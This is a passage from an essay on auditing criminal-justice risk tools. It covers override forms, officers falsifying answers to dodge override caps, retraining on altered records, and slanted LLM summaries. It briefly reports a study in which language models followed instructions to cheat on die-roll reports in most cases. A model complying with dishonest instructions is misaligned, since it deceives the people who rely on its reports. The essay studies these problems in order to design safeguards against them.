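Officers who disagree with a tool may have good reasons, so they need a place to record their opinions separately from the answers they enter. They could record a recommendation before they see the score. The score then can't influence the recommendation, and an auditor can compare the recommendation with the final decision to see how often officers changed their minds. Dutch probation officers saw the OXREC result before giving their own judgement, so a reviewer could learn very little from a judgement that matched it.

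If an officer records "detain" before filling in the form, she may look for answers that justify it. It is safer to have her submit the answers first, then record her judgement, and only then see the score. This adds a minute or two to every case, and her judgement will not be independent if she has already added up the points herself. She may also be reluctant to change her recommendation after seeing the score, even when the score gives her good reason to.

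Officials who override a score should have to give a reason. This makes selective overrides easier to find, although it doesn't necessarily improve them. Researchers discovered double-counting years later from federal probation officers' written reasons, but a better form could have caught it immediately.

A better override form would ask for the specific fact behind the decision, its source, and whether any item in the tool already covers it. If an official entered "history of heroin use", the form would warn that drug history is already in the score, but it would accept "has a bed in a treatment centre from Thursday" without a warning. These questions would make following the tool easier than disagreeing with it, and a busy official may accept a bad recommendation to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where officials followed the tool would reduce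 this imbalance.

### Where blocked overrides go

Every control on one form of discretion gives officials a reason to use another. Suppose officers override 200 of an agency's 1,000 recommendations a year, and a new rule allows only 150 overrides. If the officers change an answer in each of the other 50 cases to get the result they want, the outcomes stay the same for all 200 people. Reported compliance rises from 80% to 85%, but 50 files now contain false answers.

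Researchers call it displacement when an officer changes an answer because that is easier than openly overriding the score. An override may require a written reason, a supervisor's approval and part of a limited quota, while changing an answer takes a few seconds. Virginia's 15% limit on overrides creates an incentive to change answers instead.

There is good evidence that officers influence outcomes by means other than overrides, but not of how many overrides these means replace once overrides are limited. Besides the persuasive notes in Virginia, there is the case an officer described to Riley of a defendant with no criminal record who was charged with arson. The tool recommended release, and the officer would agree only with what she called a "caveat", a release plan involving the local community services board. That may have been a sensible way to handle an unusual case, but it changed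 the terms of the defendant's release without appearing as an override.

Riley thinks that when states standardise scoring by centralising it, they may likewise only move the variation to a later stage, such as the report to the judge. An agency could test whether an override limit leads officers to express their disagreement elsewhere by introducing the limit in half of its offices first. If scores just below the cut-off become more common only in those offices, or their notes to judges become longer and more one-sided, officers are probably expressing their disagreement through those scores or notes instead.

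Agencies should make honesty the easiest option for officers by letting them disagree openly with a score without using up a quota. An agency that finds too many bad overrides should examine the reasons for them. A hard limit on overrides is easy to enforce, but it leaves the agency with less information about what its officers are doing.

Riley prefers reforms that make the score matter less, such as a presumption of release before trial. Fewer decisions would then depend on a form. But the presumption would probably have exceptions for serious charges, and the police officer who chooses the booking charge would decide who falls under them.

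### Software that corrects for the official

Software could also compensate for a decision-maker's bias. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study a mathematical model in which an algorithm learns how a person responds to its recommendations, then adjusts those recommendations to produce its target decision.

In one of their examples, a loan manager is too pessimistic about likely borrowers. If the software reports a chance of repayment n, he acts as though the chance were:

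y = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))

When the true chance is 80%, he treats it as 67%. The software therefore reports 94%, which he treats as 80%. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. A man and a woman both deserve a rating of 0.4 on a scale where higher is better, so the software reports 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman, and the judge arrives at 0.4 for both.

This works less well once the decision-maker knows about it. Xu and Dean show that when the decision-maker responds strategically, the algorithm can communicate only a range that contains the right decision. A judge might learn that a defendant belongs in the lower half of the scale, but not exactly where.

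The model also assumes that the ideal decision is available to the algorithm and that the judge has no information of her own. The first assumption fails when officers alter answers. If an officer has changed a 5 to a 4, the software will correct for the judge's bias from the wrong starting point. Even if the method worked perfectly, the court would be knowingly showing the judge and the defendant a false number, which conflicts with the aim of making the process more honest.

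### Retraining on altered records

Designers periodically revise a tool's weights and may train newer models on thousands of old files. If officers altered those files, the next version learns from the alterations.

Suppose an agency has two groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group, 500 people have jobs and 10% of them miss court, while the other 500 are unemployed and 20% of them miss court. Officers falsely record jobs for 300 of the unemployed people in the first group and for nobody in the second. Those 300 people miss court at the same 20% rate as the other unemployed people.

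| People recorded as employed | Number | Missed court | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 800 | 110 | 13.8% |
| Second group | 500 | 50 | 10.0% |
| Both | 1,300 | 160 | 12.3% |

A model that learns from recorded employment will predict a risk of 12.3% for everyone with a recorded job. Because officers generously recorded some people without jobs as employed, this prediction is too high for the second group, whose members really do have jobs.

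The altered records also lead the model to give employment too little weight. The odds of missing court are 2.25 times as high for unemployed people as for employed people in accurate records, but only 1.78 times as high in the altered ones. A designer who sees the lower figure may reduce the points for unemployment, even though the relationship between work and court attendance hasn't changed.

The problem is worse if the model is trained to predict past decisions instead of outcomes. In the earlier example of two groups with the same true score, 37% of one group and 19% of the other went home. A model trained to predict who goes home would learn that gap if it had any information related to group membership, such as a postcode. It could then reproduce the officers' favouritism even after they had stopped making the decisions.

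The designers need a random sample of forms that someone has checked against independent evidence. More data won't fix the problem, because the extra files contain the same kind of alteration. In the example, the checked sample would show that about 23% of recorded jobs are false and that 20% of the people with false jobs miss court. Removing those 300 people and their 60 missed dates leaves 100 missed dates among 1,000 people, which is the correct rate of 10%. Agencies should also keep the original answers when they correct a form, so that designers can see how the errors arose.

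### When the input is a prompt or a pile of documents

An official using a language model can influence the result without answering any scored question, through the documents and instruction they supply. A probation officer might upload an arrest report and three letters about missed appointments, but leave out a letter from the person's employer. The resulting summary could be accurate in every sentence and still give the judge the wrong impression.

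The instructions "List the risks of releasing this man" and "List the reasons for and against release" will also produce different summaries of the same file. An officer who dislikes the first draft can ask for another, much as the Virginia officer tried out answers. Such a summary is harder to audit than a checklist, because it assigns no fixed points that would show how much an omitted letter changed the result.

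An agency can remove some of these ways officials can bias a score by having the software retrieve the whole case file and use the same instruction every time. If officials must choose documents, the log should list the ones they left out as well as the ones they included. It should also keep every draft and the exact version of the model, so that an auditor can run the case again with the full file. However, the agency would then store even more sensitive material, and a model given the whole file may include rumours that a careful officer would have left out.

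A summary can be unfair even when the facts were selected honestly. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took records of 617 older people from an English council, made versions that differed only in the person's gender, and compared almost 30,000 pairs of summaries written by language models. Google's Gemma model described men's health and care needs in stronger terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such pattern. Both models were small and are now old, and the records came from social care, not criminal justice. But a judge or social worker who read only the summary could not have noticed the difference.

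The European Commission's draft guidelines may leave some of these tools outside the EU's high-risk rules. They treat software that collects and sorts convictions and probation reports for an officer as preparatory, and therefore exempt. They also exempt software that checks a probation officer's risk form for gaps and inconsistencies. The second exemption seems harmless as long as nobody assumes that a consistent form is accurate.

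The first is more doubtful, since leaving a document out of the file can change the decision. The guidelines partly deal with this by treating connected components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A model that writes the summary a risk tool takes its answers from should therefore probably count as part of the tool, while one that only puts documents in date order probably shouldn't.

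### Does delegating to AI make people less honest?

In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves.

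Participants were less honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine, and least honest when they could give it vague instructions. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a 2. Others only had to set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, so they could get the machine to cheat without stating a false number, and 12–16% of them chose full honesty.

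In the same research, when written instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25–40% of cases and language models in roughly 60–95%. Adding a specific ban on cheating to the task reduced compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

These percentages don't measure how often officials cheat. The participants could earn small sums for themselves, while a pretrial officer earns nothing from a false answer and could lose her job over one. She is more likely to be motivated by fear of blame, sympathy or dislike, and she knows that a real person may go to jail. The models have also changed since then and may now comply at a different rate.

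The effect of the interface may transfer to officers. Asking a model to "write a report that supports detention" resembles setting a goal for profit, because the officer can get a slanted report without writing anything false. Entering "works 25 hours a week" when the defendant said ten is closer to reporting the wrong die roll. If the same psychology applies, agencies should ask officials for specific facts and not let them ask a model for a conclusion. A direct test would give real officers the same invented case and randomly assign them to one interface or the other.

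### The invented tool with these safeguards

The defendant from the first example has missed court once, has a history of drug use and works ten hours a week. Under the original process, an officer could get him released by inventing a job.

In a redesigned process, software retrieves the defendant's missed court date and finds no pending charge or violent conviction. An interviewer asks him about work and drugs, and the agency records the conversation. The interviewer enters "10 hours a week, according to the defendant" and the details of his drug use, but she doesn't see how many points each answer carries. The defendant and his lawyer check the answers before she submits them, and the software then locks that version.

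The interviewer now recommends releasing him, because his employer has offered him more hours and his sister will drive him to court. The software applies the 20-hour rule only after she has recorded this recommendation. It produces a score of 5 and recommends detention. The judge sees the score, the source of each answer and the interviewer's reasons for disagreeing. If the judge releases him, the file records that the judge overrode a score of 5.

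He goes home, just as he would have with an invented job. But anyone who later checks the tool will count him among the people who scored 5, and if he comes to court, his case will be evidence about whether the cut-off is too strict. If officers in this agency recommend release for 30 of 100 such people in one group and 10 of 100 in another, a reviewer can see the difference in the override figures and ask about it.

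The interviewer could still write "20 hours" after the interviewee has said ten. The software would return a score of 4, and the judge would see nothing unusual. Someone would have to listen to the recording or phone the employer to discover the discrepancy.
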